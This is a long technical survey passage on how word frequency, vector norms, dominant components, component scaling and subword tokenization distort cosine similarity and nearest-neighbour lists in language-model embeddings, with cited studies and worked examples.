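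Another experiment in the same study supports the idea that the vectors of frequent words carry more information about their context. It placed each of 500 random words in the same 30 sentences and trained a classifier to tell from a word's vector which sentence it came from. The classifier was wrong 4.5% of the time for words that occurred fewer than 1,000 times in training and less than 0.07% of the time for words that occurred more than 100,000 times.

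Frequent words were harder to identify from their vectors. The study trained classifiers on one occurrence of each of 1,000 words, then tested them on further occurrences. The error rate was 3% for words that appeared 100 to 1,000 times in the language model's training data and 40% for words that appeared over 10 million times. Together, these results suggest that a frequent word's vector contains relatively more information about the sentence and less about the word. Two occurrences of "carry" with the same meaning could therefore have a low cosine similarity because their sentences are about different things.

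Nagata and Tanaka-Ishii interpret this spread as meaning. They assume that each use of a word in a different context has a slightly different meaning, and measure a word's contextual diversity by how widely its vectors spread in direction. Their measure is

v = (1 − l²) / (l(d − l²))

where l is the mean resultant length and d is the number of components. In a model with about a thousand components, a fall in the average cosine from 0.70 to 0.50 roughly doubles v.

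They found that v rises with frequency as a power law in English and Japanese text, and in 27 Bible corpora covering 24 languages. The average exponent in the Bible corpora was 0.043, so a word ten times as frequent has about 10% more diversity. They averaged words in groups of 100 with similar frequency ranks before fitting the law, so its good fit is little evidence that individual words follow it closely.

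Their result shows that spread rises with frequency across many kinds of text, but not whether the extra spread is meaning or distortion, because v is defined so that all of it counts as meaning. Zhou and colleagues' comparison with human judgements is better evidence that at least some is distortion. People said that "avoid" meant the same thing in both sentences, and BERT's vectors matched such judgements less well for frequent words.

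To separate frequency from use, a researcher could replace a random 1% of the occurrences of "carry" in the training data with an invented word and train a model on the result. The two words would have the same meanings and the same mix of contexts, but "carry" would be 99 times as frequent. If "carry" still had the wider spread, frequency would be the cause. Each word would need to be a single token so that subword splitting didn't affect the result.

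A permutation test for a difference in spread between two words can be misleading when their means point in different directions. The test shuffles occurrences between the words to see how large a difference would arise by chance. If each word has M = 0.70 after scaling and their means are perpendicular, a half-and-half mixture has M = 0.35, so the shuffled groups are much more spread out than either word. Before shuffling, Ehara reflects one word's vectors so that the two means point in the same direction. This doesn't change either word's spread, and it reduced false positives by 32.5%.

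### When the neighbours are the same word

A frequent word's occurrences spread out, but they usually remain closer to each other than to other words. Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026), in *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, measured this in Qwen3-8B, a left-to-right language model. They took passages from Wikipedia, cut each off at a noun in its fourth sentence, and recorded the noun's vector at every layer. Each sample had 10,000 vectors divided equally among its nouns, from 25 nouns with 400 occurrences each to 5,000 with two each.

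Each occurrence of a noun was scored by the share of its nearest neighbours that were the same noun. The number of neighbours checked equalled the number of other occurrences of that noun, so a perfect cluster would score 1. In the early and middle layers, the share was close to 1 for every sample. In the last layers, it fell to about 0.2–0.4 for the samples with many different nouns. This is still far above chance, which is about 0.001 for a sample of 1,000 nouns.

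Osman and colleagues cannot fully explain the fall. In the last layers, the vector may depend less on the noun just read and more on what is likely to follow it, because these layers prepare to predict the next token.

A neighbour list from a model's middle layers may therefore mostly show that the model can recognize a word. Suppose that, on average, eight of the ten nearest neighbours of a legal term's occurrences are also legal terms. If seven of those eight are other occurrences of the same term, only one of the remaining three neighbours is a different legal term, which is much weaker evidence for a group of legal terms than eight out of ten.

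The number of occurrences in the sample affects the lists too. If each word has m occurrences, a list of k neighbours can include at most m − 1 of the same word, so the share from other words must be at least

1 − (m − 1)/k

when k is larger than m − 1. With 20 occurrences of each word, a list of ten can consist entirely of the same word, but at least 62% of a list of 50 must come from other words. In a sample of running text, "carry" may have enough occurrences to fill its own lists, while a word that appears twice has to have other words among its neighbours. The rare word then seems to belong to a semantic group and the frequent one seems isolated, just because of how many times each occurs.

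Osman and colleagues found that the choice of sample can change whether nouns or prepositions have the higher intrinsic dimension in Qwen3-8B. Nouns had the higher dimension in a sample of over 2,600 nouns and about 43 prepositions, but prepositions did when each class had 25 words of similar frequency, with 400 occurrences of each word.

Before claiming to have found a semantic group in contextual vectors, a researcher should either report the share of neighbours that are the same word or exclude those neighbours. As with hubs, the researcher should exclude them before computing the neighbour lists. It also helps to decide in advance whether "carry" and "carries" count as the same word, and to include each remaining word only once per list. Otherwise, ten occurrences of "lawyer" could look like ten separate pieces of evidence about "attorney".

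### Do recent models have the same bias?

No one seems to have published a replication of Zhou and colleagues' comparison with human judgements that uses a recent decoder, meaning a left-to-right model such as Llama or Qwen. The claim that cosine underestimates the similarity of frequent words therefore remains a finding about BERT.

Evidence on related questions is mixed. Nagata and Tanaka-Ishii found that spread also rises with frequency in left-to-right models, but these needed about 14 times as many parameters as models trained to fill in masked words before this pattern became visible. The trade-off between M and V is also weaker in GPT-2, so BERT's numbers may not hold for other models. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, studied how five Pythia models copy sequences of tokens from different frequency bands. The parts of the model that their method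 identified as responsible differed between bands but were largely interchangeable, and they found no reliable evidence that the models computed the answer differently. They didn't measure cosine between occurrences, so their results don't show whether the bias exists in Pythia.

Running WiC on a decoder would take some adjustment, because a decoder's vector for a word depends only on the text up to that point. In "Sound carries well over water", the vector for "carries" can reflect "Sound" but not "water", although the people who labelled the pair read the whole sentence. One solution is to give the model the sentence twice and take the vector from the second copy, though the repetition might affect the vectors. A good replication would also report every layer separately, since the last few may behave quite differently from the middle ones.

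## Vector norm and the choice of similarity measure

The choice of similarity measure can decide which neighbour comes first, as the example near the start showed. Dot product, cosine and Euclidean distance can even each pick a different one. Among A = (6, 6), B = (0.5, 0) and C = (2, 1), the query q = (2, 0) has the highest dot product with A, the highest cosine with B and the smallest Euclidean distance to C. By dot product, q is more similar to A than to itself, since q · A is 12 and q · q is 4.

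The measures disagree because they treat vector norm differently. Doubling a candidate's norm doubles its dot product with q but leaves its cosine unchanged. For a fixed direction, the candidate's Euclidean distance to q is smallest when its norm equals ‖q‖ times its cosine with q, so a candidate at right angles to q is closest when its norm is zero.

Most vocabulary entries are nearly orthogonal, so Euclidean distance can heavily favour short vectors. A query of norm 1 is 1.02 away from an unrelated, orthogonal token of norm 0.2. A related token of norm 1 is closer only if its cosine with the query is above 0.48, and in Qwen3-8B's input matrix a token's highest cosine with any other token averages just 0.23. Short vectors can then fill the Euclidean neighbour lists, which would explain why hubs take up so much more of those lists than of the cosine ones.

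### Norm and information gain

In word2vec, the length of a word's vector carries information, which cosine similarity ignores. *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain* (Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira, 2022) shows that a word's squared norm is closely related to how much information the word gives about the words around it. People usually choose cosine because they assume that direction carries a word's meaning and length is a nuisance.

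Word2vec's skip-gram method learns a word vector u and a context vector v for every word. It trains them to distinguish the real neighbours of a word w from random words drawn from a distribution q. If training succeeded perfectly, the probability of finding w′ near w would be

p(w′ | w) = ν q(w′) exp(u_w · v_w′)

where ν is the number of random words per real neighbour. The vector u_w therefore determines the whole distribution of words around w. The information gain of w is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between that distribution and the overall distribution of words in the corpus:

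KL(w) = Σ p(w′ | w) log [p(w′ | w) / p(w′)]

Information gain is close to zero for "the", which appears near almost any word, and high for a word that appears only in specialized text. In text8, a corpus of 17 million words, it is 0.04 for "the" and 10.24 for "stenella", a genus of dolphins.

The link to norm comes from a quadratic approximation. Let u₀ be the vector that would give the overall distribution of words. KL(w) is zero when u_w equals u₀ and can never be negative, so it has a minimum there, and a smooth function is roughly quadratic near its minimum. This gives

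2KL(w) ≈ (u_w − u₀)ᵀ G (u_w − u₀)

where G is the frequency-weighted covariance matrix of the context vectors. Training doesn't produce u₀, so Oyama and colleagues replace it with ū, the frequency-weighted mean of the word vectors. The result is

2KL(w) ≈ ‖G^½ (u_w − ū)‖²

Subtracting ū centres the vectors. Multiplying by G^½, a whitening-like transform, stretches them along the directions in which context vectors vary most. After both steps, a vector's squared norm is about twice the information gain.

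Oyama and colleagues tested this on 300-dimensional vectors trained on text8. Even without the transform, a straight line relating squared norm to information gain had an R² of 0.831 for words with more than 1,000 occurrences. The theory predicts a slope of 1 for the transformed vectors. The measured slope was 1.384, or 0.909 when they estimated u₀ from the vectors for "the", "of" and "and". The relationship is clear, but the constant is only approximate. The approximation should be worst for the most informative words, as they are furthest from u₀.

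Information gain is confounded with frequency. Rare words tend to be more specific, but a word seen only a few times also has an unrepresentative sample of neighbours by chance, which inflates its apparent information gain. Shuffling the corpus gives an estimate of this inflation.

Oyama and colleagues show that word frequency can make comparisons of vector norm misleading. They used norm to pick the more general of two words, such as "cat" over "munchkin", on the assumption that the general word has the shorter vector. The word with the smaller raw squared norm was usually the more frequent one, so the method was right for 94% of pairs in which the general word was more frequent, but for only 25% of pairs in which it was less frequent. After they subtracted an estimate of frequency's contribution to the norm, the figures were 76% and 62%.

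The theory also extends to language models with a softmax output, with the context vector in place of u_w. If the context vector is long after centring and transforming, the model's prediction at that position differs a lot from the overall distribution of tokens. Oyama and colleagues found that this held approximately in RoBERTa and Llama 2, though less clearly than in word2vec. This finding doesn't establish what the length of a token's input or output embedding means.

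### Do frequent tokens have longer or shorter vectors?

Published claims about this conflict. Yokoi and colleagues explain part of the disagreement by comparing two models of how a context c predicts a word w:

| Model | Probability of w in context c | Which words have long vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | proportional to exp(w · c) | Frequent ones |
| Skip-gram with negative sampling | proportional to p(w) exp(w · c) | Informative ones, which are often rare |

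In the skip-gram model, the factor p(w) accounts for a word's frequency, so the vectors only have to encode how the context changes its probability. A plain softmax has no such factor, so the vectors also have to encode frequency.

If context vectors are spread evenly over all directions, a word vector's length reflects the word's frequency. A long word vector has a large positive dot product with some contexts and a large negative one with others. Because the exponential function grows quickly, the positive products dominate the average, giving the word a higher overall probability. Under these assumptions, squared norm increases linearly with log frequency.

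But the context vectors of a real language model usually have a direction in common, so a model can also encode frequency in each output embedding's component along that direction. The sign of the link between norm and frequency is then not fixed. Consider three tokens whose individual parts all have length 1:

| Occurrences | Component −3, −2, −1: norm | Component −1, 0, 1: norm | Component 1, 2, 3: norm |
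|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.16 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| 10,000 | 2.24 | 1.00 | 2.24 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 3.16 |

The only difference between the versions is a constant added to every token's component. This raises or lowers all the scores in a given context by the same amount, so the softmax probabilities are identical. Yet frequent tokens have the shortest vectors in the first version and the longest in the last, while in the middle one the relationship is U-shaped. The model's predictions can't tell us which to expect. That depends on the starting values, the optimizer and weight decay. (In a tied model, the constant would also change the inputs, so it wouldn't be free.)

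This helps explain an apparent exception to the softmax rule. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) reports that tokens with a lower probability of being generated tend to have longer output embeddings, and discusses GPT-2, which trains with a softmax. The paper estimates this probability from the score that the bias of the final layer normalization gives a token in every context, so the estimate is a proxy for frequency rather than a count.

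*Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) uses actual token counts from OpenWebText and reports a rank correlation of −0.63 between a token's count and the variance of its embedding's components. If the components average about zero, the variance is roughly the squared norm divided by the number of components, so rarer tokens tended to have longer vectors here too.

Other claims have less evidence. Bernas and colleagues state that frequent tokens have smaller norms, but they rely on earlier work, including the word2vec study by Oyama and colleagues. Their own experiment measured how far embeddings moved during training, so it doesn't show that the rule holds in Pythia or SmolLM2.

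The stage of training also matters. Lopardo and colleagues found flat norms in OLMo-1B's separate input matrix after 10,000 steps, but that matrix had hardly changed by then. Even after 20,000 steps, its embeddings had an average cosine of 0.87 with their starting values, compared with 0.56 for the output embeddings. In the tied model, about 70% of the shared matrix's gradient early in training came from the output side, which is consistent with its norms following the output pattern. Each result comes from a single training run.

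| Vectors | Norm as frequency rises |
|---|---|
| Word2vec skip-gram | Tends to fall |
| GPT-2, tied matrix | Tends to fall, judged by a proxy |
| OLMo-1B, separate input matrix, early in training | Hardly changes |
| OLMo-1B, separate output matrix and tied matrix, early in training | Rises up to about 10,000 occurrences, then falls |
| Llama-style model with 1 billion parameters (*TIDE*) | Rises |

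No general rule covers all of these, so anyone who needs the sign of the relationship between frequency and norm has to measure it in the matrix they are using. Plotting the median norm in each frequency band is better than computing a single correlation, which could be near zero if the norm rises and then falls with frequency. Under-trained tokens should have their own band, since their norms may reflect their starting values or weight decay.

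The input and output matrices also need separate plots. *Representational Capacity* found that in untied models, a token's input embedding is largely orthogonal to its output embedding. In OLMo-1B, Lopardo and colleagues measured an average cosine of 0.01 between the two. It rose to only 0.44 after they rotated one matrix to match the other as closely as possible, so much of the structure differs by more than a rotation. A cosine between one token's input embedding and another's output embedding therefore means very little in these models.

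### Cosine keeps the frequency direction

Scaling every vector to length 1 removes norm as a direct influence, but a model can also encode frequency in direction. If a token's component along some unit direction d̂ is a + b log n, where n is its count, then its cosine with that direction is

(a + b log n) / ‖w‖

Dividing by the norm would remove frequency from this expression only if the norm happened to be proportional to the numerator.

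Liu and colleagues found such a direction in the output matrices of all four model families they tested. When they plotted Llama-3.2-3B's output embeddings along the two directions of greatest variation, rare tokens were at one end and articles and punctuation at the other. They saw the same gradient in every model they studied. Frequency therefore contributes to some of the largest differences between these vectors, and scaling them to unit length won't generally remove its effect.

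The direction also has a useful function in the model. Liu and colleagues measured how strongly each context vector pointed along it while the model processed Wikipedia passages. The value was high at the start of a passage and fell as the context became more informative. When they spliced in a second article, the value jumped and then fell again. The model seems to rely on overall token frequencies when the context provides little information.

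There is similar evidence for input embeddings. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* applied layer normalization directly to them, which made their norms about equal, and still recovered information about token counts. Each attention head in the first layer has a term for how much it favours a token regardless of the other tokens. That term's rank correlation with frequency was −0.68 in one head and −0.31 in another.

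### Discounting the norms of frequent words

The bias in BERT's contextual vectors goes the other way, with cosine underestimating the similarity of frequent words. Wannasuphoprasit, Zhou and Bollegala (2023), in *Solving Cosine Similarity Underestimation between High Frequency Words by ℓ2 Norm Discounting*, tried to correct it through the norms. They averaged each word's final-layer vectors over its occurrences and found that the norm of this average rose with log frequency. The correlation was 0.38 for ordinary words and 0.17 for stop words such as "the". (In BERT's middle layer, Yamagiwa and Shimodaira found the opposite trend for tokens, so the sign can vary even within one model.)

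Their discounted cosine is

cos_α(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ α(ψₓ) ‖y‖ α(ψᵧ)), with α(ψ) = 1 + m(b − log ψ)

where ψ is a word's frequency. They fitted m and b to the training pairs in WiC, separately for stop words and other words. For other words, m was 0.00427 and b was 4.821. Assuming natural logarithms, a word with a million occurrences has an α of 0.96, so a cosine of 0.70 between two of its occurrences becomes 0.76. For a word with 1,000 occurrences, it becomes 0.71.

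They suspected that frequent words have low cosines because their large norms are in the denominator. This can't be the whole explanation, because lengthening a vector increases the numerator by the same factor. Both vectors in a WiC pair belong to the same word, so dividing their cosine by α² and comparing the result with a threshold θ is the same as comparing the ordinary cosine with θα². The method is therefore equivalent to lowering the threshold for frequent words, from the fitted 0.545 to about 0.50 for a word with a million occurrences.

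| Result on WiC's development set | Plain cosine | Discounted cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: same-meaning pairs found | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Precision: pairs labelled "same" that were | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| F1, which combines the two | 0.68 | 0.71 |

Wannasuphoprasit and colleagues also report that discounting made the decline in cosine with frequency about half as steep, for both same-meaning and different-meaning pairs. Raising the scores of both groups finds more true matches but produces more false ones. They don't give the accuracy with discounting, but if half the pairs have the same meaning, its precision and recall imply about 65%, slightly below the 67% they report as the best for plain cosine. Discounting therefore reduces the frequency trend but doesn't improve the measure's overall ability to distinguish meanings. They tested it only on BERT and in English.

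It would not change a neighbour list much either. The query's α is the same for every candidate, so only the candidates' factors can change the order. With these fitted values, the factor for a candidate with a million occurrences raises its cosine by about 4%, which is only enough to reorder near-ties.

### A few components can dominate cosine

The cosine between vectors u and v is a sum over components, where component i contributes uᵢvᵢ / (‖u‖‖v‖). If one component is much larger than the rest, it can determine nearly the whole sum. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, measured these contributions in BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet, using half a million random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. Each model has 768 components per vector. In layers 10 and 11 of XLNet, a single component contributed over 99% of the average cosine.

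A large component changes the order of the cosines if it varies between tokens, but if it is nearly constant, it raises every cosine with little effect on their order. To see which kind the largest contributors were, Timkey and van Schijndel removed them and checked how much of the variance in the original cosines the remaining components could explain.

| Model | Input embeddings, without the top component | Final layer, without the top component | Final layer, without the top three |
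|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100% | 82% | 23% |
| BERT | 100% | 21% | 21% |
| RoBERTa | 81% | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet | 100% | 3% | 2% |

Removing one to three of the 768 components in the final layers largely changed which tokens looked similar. Removing components had little effect on the input embeddings or on older word vectors (word2vec and GloVe). The problem therefore mainly affects contextual vectors, at least in these models.

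Timkey and van Schijndel also set each component to zero in turn and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The components that dominated cosine similarity did not have a similarly large effect on the predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer. These components also correlated strongly with a token's position in the text and with punctuation, which have little to do with word meaning.

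In *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022), the size of certain components in BERT and RoBERTa correlated with how often the token occurred in the training data. Where such a component dominates cosine similarity, two tokens can look similar just because they are about equally common. Work by Macocco et al. suggests that the link between component size and frequency also exists in more recent models.

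Disabling 48 parameters tied to these outlier dimensions, out of BERT-base's 110 million, lowered its score by nearly 30% on MNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another. This doesn't necessarily contradict Timkey and van Schijndel, because a dimension can matter to a model without mattering more than all the others. The studies also define the dimensions differently. *BERT Busters* (2021), which described the effect first, looked for dimensions whose layer-normalization scale and bias were both at least three standard deviations from the mean in at least half the layers, while Timkey and van Schijndel looked for large contributions to cosine similarity.

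One response is to standardize each component, which brings cosine closer to human similarity judgements, according to Timkey and van Schijndel. Another is to use Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the components of each vector from smallest to largest and correlates the ranks. For u = (100, 1, 2, 3) and v = (100, 3, 2, 1), the cosine is 0.9996 because of the large first component, while the rank correlation is 0.20 because the other three components are in opposite orders.

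Rank correlation also has drawbacks. It discards the sizes of the components, so a tiny difference that changes their order counts as much as a large one. It also depends on the coordinate axes, so rotating all the vectors alters the ranks even though it leaves the cosines unchanged. And it won't remove a frequency direction that is spread over hundreds of components. The choice of measure made little difference in Papadimitriou and Prince's tests, but they studied Pythia's input embeddings, and oversized components seem to cause the least trouble in input embeddings.

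### Cosines that depend on arbitrary scaling

Even when no component is oversized, the relative scale of the components may be arbitrary. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) shows this for a linear recommender model, which predicts a user's interest in an item from the dot product of the user's and item's vectors.

Suppose the user is (1, 2) and two items are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The predicted scores are 3 and −1, and the items have a cosine of 0. Multiplying the first component of every item by 3 and dividing the first component of every user by 3 changes the user to (⅓, 2) and the items to (3, 1) and (3, −1). The scores are still 3 and −1, but the items now have a cosine of 0.8, so two versions of a model with identical predictions can give different similarities for the same items.

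The regularization, the penalty that keeps a model's weights small, determines whether training leaves this freedom. If the penalty applies only to the product of the user and item matrices, any such rescaling gives an equally good solution. Steck and colleagues show that in a full-sized model, one choice of scaling makes every item perpendicular to every other. If the penalty applies to each matrix separately, as weight decay does, the solution is unique apart from rotations, which don't affect cosine. Its cosines still may not be meaningful, and Steck and colleagues leave open whether they are the best guide to similarity.

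They confirmed the effect on simulated data with 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters. Rescaling the same trained model greatly changed which items appeared to belong together. They didn't test language models, but expect similar or worse problems there because regularization can differ between layers.

Many language models have an exact counterpart of this freedom. Their final normalization step multiplies each component of the context vector by a learned gain before the model takes dot products with the output embeddings. In an untied model, tripling one component of every output embedding and dividing the matching gain (and bias, if there is one) by 3 leaves every prediction unchanged but changes the cosines between output embeddings. Multiplying each embedding component by its gain before computing cosines removes this particular ambiguity, though it doesn't guarantee that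 the new cosines reflect similarity in meaning better.

*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem comes from training with one measure and evaluating with another. A model trained with all its embeddings at length 1 can't rescale components freely, and ranking by cosine is then the same as ranking by Euclidean distance. This is a fair defence of models trained this way, but the paper also accepts the warning for embeddings trained with dot products, which include the output embeddings of ordinary language models.

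Steck and colleagues suggest comparing items by the model's predictions instead. For a language model, this could mean correlating the scores it gives two tokens across a large sample of contexts. Rescaling can't affect the result, because it doesn't affect the scores. But the result depends on the sample, so legal texts and novels might produce different neighbours for the same token.

### Choosing a measure

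The right measure depends on the claim. The dot product between a context vector and the output embeddings is the natural choice for claims about what the model predicts, because the model computes it. Cosine is a reasonable default for claims that vocabulary entries are similar, since it keeps very long or very short vectors from filling the neighbour lists. For contextual vectors from late layers, it makes sense to check the largest components before trusting cosine. Researchers should choose a measure before looking at the neighbour lists, or they may end up with whichever one gives the tidiest group.

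It also helps to recompute the result with at least Euclidean distance and a rank correlation, and to report how many of each token's ten nearest neighbours stay the same across measures. If a group of tokens appears under some measures but not others, that difference can often help identify what caused the group.

| Where the group appears | Possible reason | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| By Euclidean distance but not by cosine | The vectors are short | Their norm percentiles |
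| By dot product only | The vectors are long | Their norm percentiles |
| By cosine but not by rank correlation | A few components dominate | Cosine without the largest one to five components |
| By cosine on output embeddings, but not after including the gains | The scaling of the components | Correlations between the tokens' scores across contexts |

A group that appears under every measure could still be due to frequency, because a frequency direction can affect all of them.

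## How subword splitting changes neighbours

Changing the similarity measure doesn't remove the effects of tokenization. The neighbour list of "appeal", for example, might contain "Appeal", "appeals", a word fragment, and a rare legal term that the tokenizer split into three pieces. "Appeal" is the same word with a capital letter, and "appeals" is related in both spelling and meaning. The fragment has no meaning of its own. The legal term's place in the list depends on how the researcher combined its three pieces into one vector.

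### Fragments with no meaning of their own

Llama 2's tokenizer splits "northeastern" into " n", "ort", "he" and "astern". None of these pieces corresponds to a unit such as "north" or "east", as Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) point out in *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*. Similarly, no one could work out what "patrolling" means from "pat" and "rolling".

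A subword piece has only one input embedding, however many words contain it. BERT splits "hitchhiking" into "hitch", "##hi" and "##king", where ## marks a piece that continues a word. The embedding of "##king" therefore reflects "hitchhiking" and every other word whose split includes "##king". Its neighbours reflect that mixture, so they can't be treated as the neighbours of "king".

Some fragments stand for a particular word. Llama 2 splits "Hawaii" into " Hawai" and "i", and few other words begin with " Hawai", so this fragment could well end up near the names of other islands. A simple check is the share of a fragment's occurrences that come from its most common word. If the share is 95%, the fragment can reasonably represent that word, but if it is only a few percent, the fragment's neighbours are unlikely to mean much.

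Fragments might also lie close together just because they are fragments. This effect seems small in BERT's input embeddings. In *The Impact of Word Splitting on the Semantic Content*, Garí Soler, Labeau and Clavel (2024) found that random continuation pieces had an average cosine similarity of 0.46, compared with 0.44 for random tokens that can begin a word.

### The same word in several forms

One word can have up to six vocabulary entries that differ only in capitalisation and whether they start with a space. Land and Meister (2026) looked for such duplicates among the 10,000 most frequent English words in cl100k, an OpenAI vocabulary (*Explicit Boundary Markers for Subword Vocabularies*). The vocabulary stores 3,784 of these words whole, in an average of 4.2 forms each, and 771 of them have all six. When a word has six forms, the other five could fill half of a list of its ten nearest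 neighbours.

Schäfer, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *On the Effect of (Near) Duplicate Subwords in Language Modelling*, measured how similar the embeddings of two tokens with exactly the same meaning become. They duplicated all 16,000 tokens in a vocabulary and picked one of the two copies at random for each occurrence in the training text, so both copies had the same mix of contexts. In a small GPT-2-style model, the copies' input embeddings had an average cosine similarity of about 0.8, and higher for frequent tokens. The copies start at different random positions and need many updates to converge, so even perfect synonyms can look dissimilar if they are rare.

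Real duplicates are less alike than these copies. When Schäfer and colleagues merged tokens that differed only in small details, such as a leading space or a capital letter, their models usually predicted text worse. One possible reason is that a token without a leading space can also be part of a longer word. In Llama 2, "he" is a piece of "northeastern", while " he" is usually the pronoun.

A word can also split into a different number of tokens depending on whether it has a leading space. In cl100k, 5,178 words are a single token in one form but several in the other. For example, a tokenizer may store " together" whole but split "together" into "to" and "gether". A researcher who tokenizes words from a list without adding a leading space may therefore get pieces that rarely occur in running text. Land and Meister found this effect when they scored how well an ordinary BPE tokenizer's output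 matched English morphology, with credit for words left whole. Adding a leading space to each word raised the score from 0.19 to 0.70.

For a claim about meaning, it makes sense to remove all but one form of each word before computing neighbour lists, as with hubs. The one to keep is normally the form with a leading space.

### When shared spelling is evidence of shared meaning

*Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (Conti, Astruc and colleagues, 2025) lists the nearest neighbours of "ashamed" in a BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews. The table below adds each neighbour's edit distance from "ashamed", the smallest number of single-letter insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one word into the other. Dividing this distance by the length of the longer word makes long and short words easier to compare.

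| Neighbour in the input embeddings | Edit distance from "ashamed" | Divided by the longer word's length |
|---|---|---|
| embarrassed | 7 | 0.64 |
| proud | 6 | 0.86 |
| shame | 2 | 0.29 |
| afraid | 4 | 0.57 |

Only "shame" is obviously similar in spelling to "ashamed", and it's also related in meaning. Deleting it as a spelling neighbour would remove good evidence. BERT gives the two words separate embeddings, and its input contains no information about the letters they share. Training must have brought them together because of how people use them.

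Inflections, such as "appeal" and "appeals", and derivations, such as "shame" and "ashamed", can be real evidence of shared meaning, because words with a common root tend to appear in texts about the same things. However, they don't show that a model groups different concepts. If a group of twenty legal terms consists of five roots with four endings each, a researcher has evidence about only five terms. Reporting the result both for all the words and for one word per root makes this visible.

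Words with similar spellings can also have unrelated meanings. "Marina" and "marinate" are two edits apart, just like "shame" and "ashamed", but only the second pair is related in meaning. As a baseline, the researcher can match each related pair in the proposed group with an unrelated pair at a similar edit distance, then compare the average cosines. If the unrelated pairs' average cosine is nearly as high, shared spelling or something correlated with it may explain the group.

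### Turning pieces into a word vector

When a tokenizer splits a word into several pieces, choosing a vector for the word means assuming where the model stores its meaning. Suppose an encoder such as BERT and a left-to-right decoder such as Llama both split "hitchhiking" into "hitch", "hi" and "king".

| Vector | What it assumes in an encoder | What it assumes in a decoder |
|---|---|---|
| First piece, "hitch" | The model has added information from the later pieces | "hitch" is enough to identify the word, since the model hasn't read the rest |
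| Last piece, "king" | The model has added information from the earlier pieces | The model has already assembled the word at this position |
| Average of the three | Each piece contributes equally to the meaning | The same, even for pieces that the model processed before the word was complete |
| Last piece in a later layer | The layer still represents this word more than the rest of the sentence | The word is complete, but the layer isn't yet mostly about predicting the next token |

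In a decoder, "hitch" has the same vector whether "hiking" or "ed" follows, as long as the text before it is the same. Representing each word by its first piece would therefore give "hitchhiking" and "hitched" identical vectors. An encoder reads in both directions, so its vectors for the two words can differ at every piece.

Averaging can also create neighbours. Suppose all pieces have equal norms and are perpendicular to one another, as the input embeddings of many models roughly are. If one word has p pieces, another has q, and m of them are the same, with no piece repeated within a word, the cosine between the averages is

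m / √(pq)

BERT splits "loafing" into "loaf" and "##ing". Any other two-piece word ending in "##ing" would have a cosine of 0.5 with it, whatever the word means. That is more than twice the average nearest-neighbour cosine in Qwen3-8B, so one shared ending could outweigh similarity in meaning. Averaging input embeddings also discards the order of the pieces.

A later layer can avoid some of these problems, but its vectors are harder to interpret. In the model that Conti and colleagues studied, "ashamed" still had sensible neighbours in the middle layers. By the last layer, its closest input embeddings included "2005", "courses" and an end-of-segment marker.

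The surrounding sentence can also affect how close two words' vectors are. Jaiswal and colleagues put pairs such as "ibuprofen" and "acetaminophen" into the same template sentences in a Llama-style model with 1 billion parameters. The distance between the two tokens' vectors stayed close to zero until the last few layers. They used Euclidean distance, so the small values may partly reflect shorter vectors in the earlier layers. Even so, researchers who use one template for every word should check how close unrelated words are in that template.

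### Split and unsplit words in BERT

To measure how much splitting affects similarity estimates, Garí Soler and colleagues built SPLIT-SIM, a dataset of about 100,000 pairs of English nouns and verbs. Existing datasets were of little use because, in several of them, BERT leaves both words whole in about 95% of the pairs. In BERT's version of SPLIT-SIM, a third of the pairs have no split word, a third have one and a third have two. The dataset separates nouns from verbs, and words with one sense from words with several.

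The study averaged each word's contextual vectors over ten sentences from C4, a large web corpus. Its reference for similarity was a measure based on how closely two words are related in WordNet's hierarchy. This measure is a rough guide, since it rates "accordion" and "guitar" at 0.80 but "ethanol" and "fuel" at 0.46. For nouns, its correlation with human ratings was 0.55–0.64 on three datasets and 0.24 on a fourth, whose ratings are less reliable.

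The table shows how well BERT's cosines agreed with this reference at the best layer for each type of pair. The last column uses the vector of a word's longest piece instead of the average of its pieces.

| Words | Neither word split | One split, average | Both split, average | Both split, longest piece |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns with one sense | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Verbs with one sense | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.32 |
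| Nouns with several senses | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Verbs with several senses | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Averaging the vectors of a word's pieces was the best method overall. In BERT, weighting each piece by its length usually did slightly worse, and keeping only the longest piece did much worse. The same was broadly true of ELECTRA, which has BERT's architecture but a different training task. In XLNet, which uses another tokenizer, keeping only the longest piece performed closer to averaging.

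Splitting lowered the correlation for most kinds of words, but not for nouns with several senses. Split words are rarer, which could explain part of the decline, so Garí Soler and colleagues repeated the comparison on words from a narrow frequency range. For nouns with one sense, the correlation was 0.52 when neither word in a pair was split, 0.47 when one was and 0.44 when both were. The declines for verbs were similar but not statistically significant in BERT, partly because there were far fewer verb pairs.

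They also expected words with more pieces to have worse vectors, because they assumed that short pieces carry less meaning. In BERT, the opposite was often true. Among pairs of split words with at most five pieces in total, the correlation was 0.37 for one-sense nouns and 0.35 for one-sense verbs, compared with 0.49 and 0.51 for pairs with six or more. The number of pieces made little difference for words with several senses, and the results for ELECTRA and XLNet were mixed.

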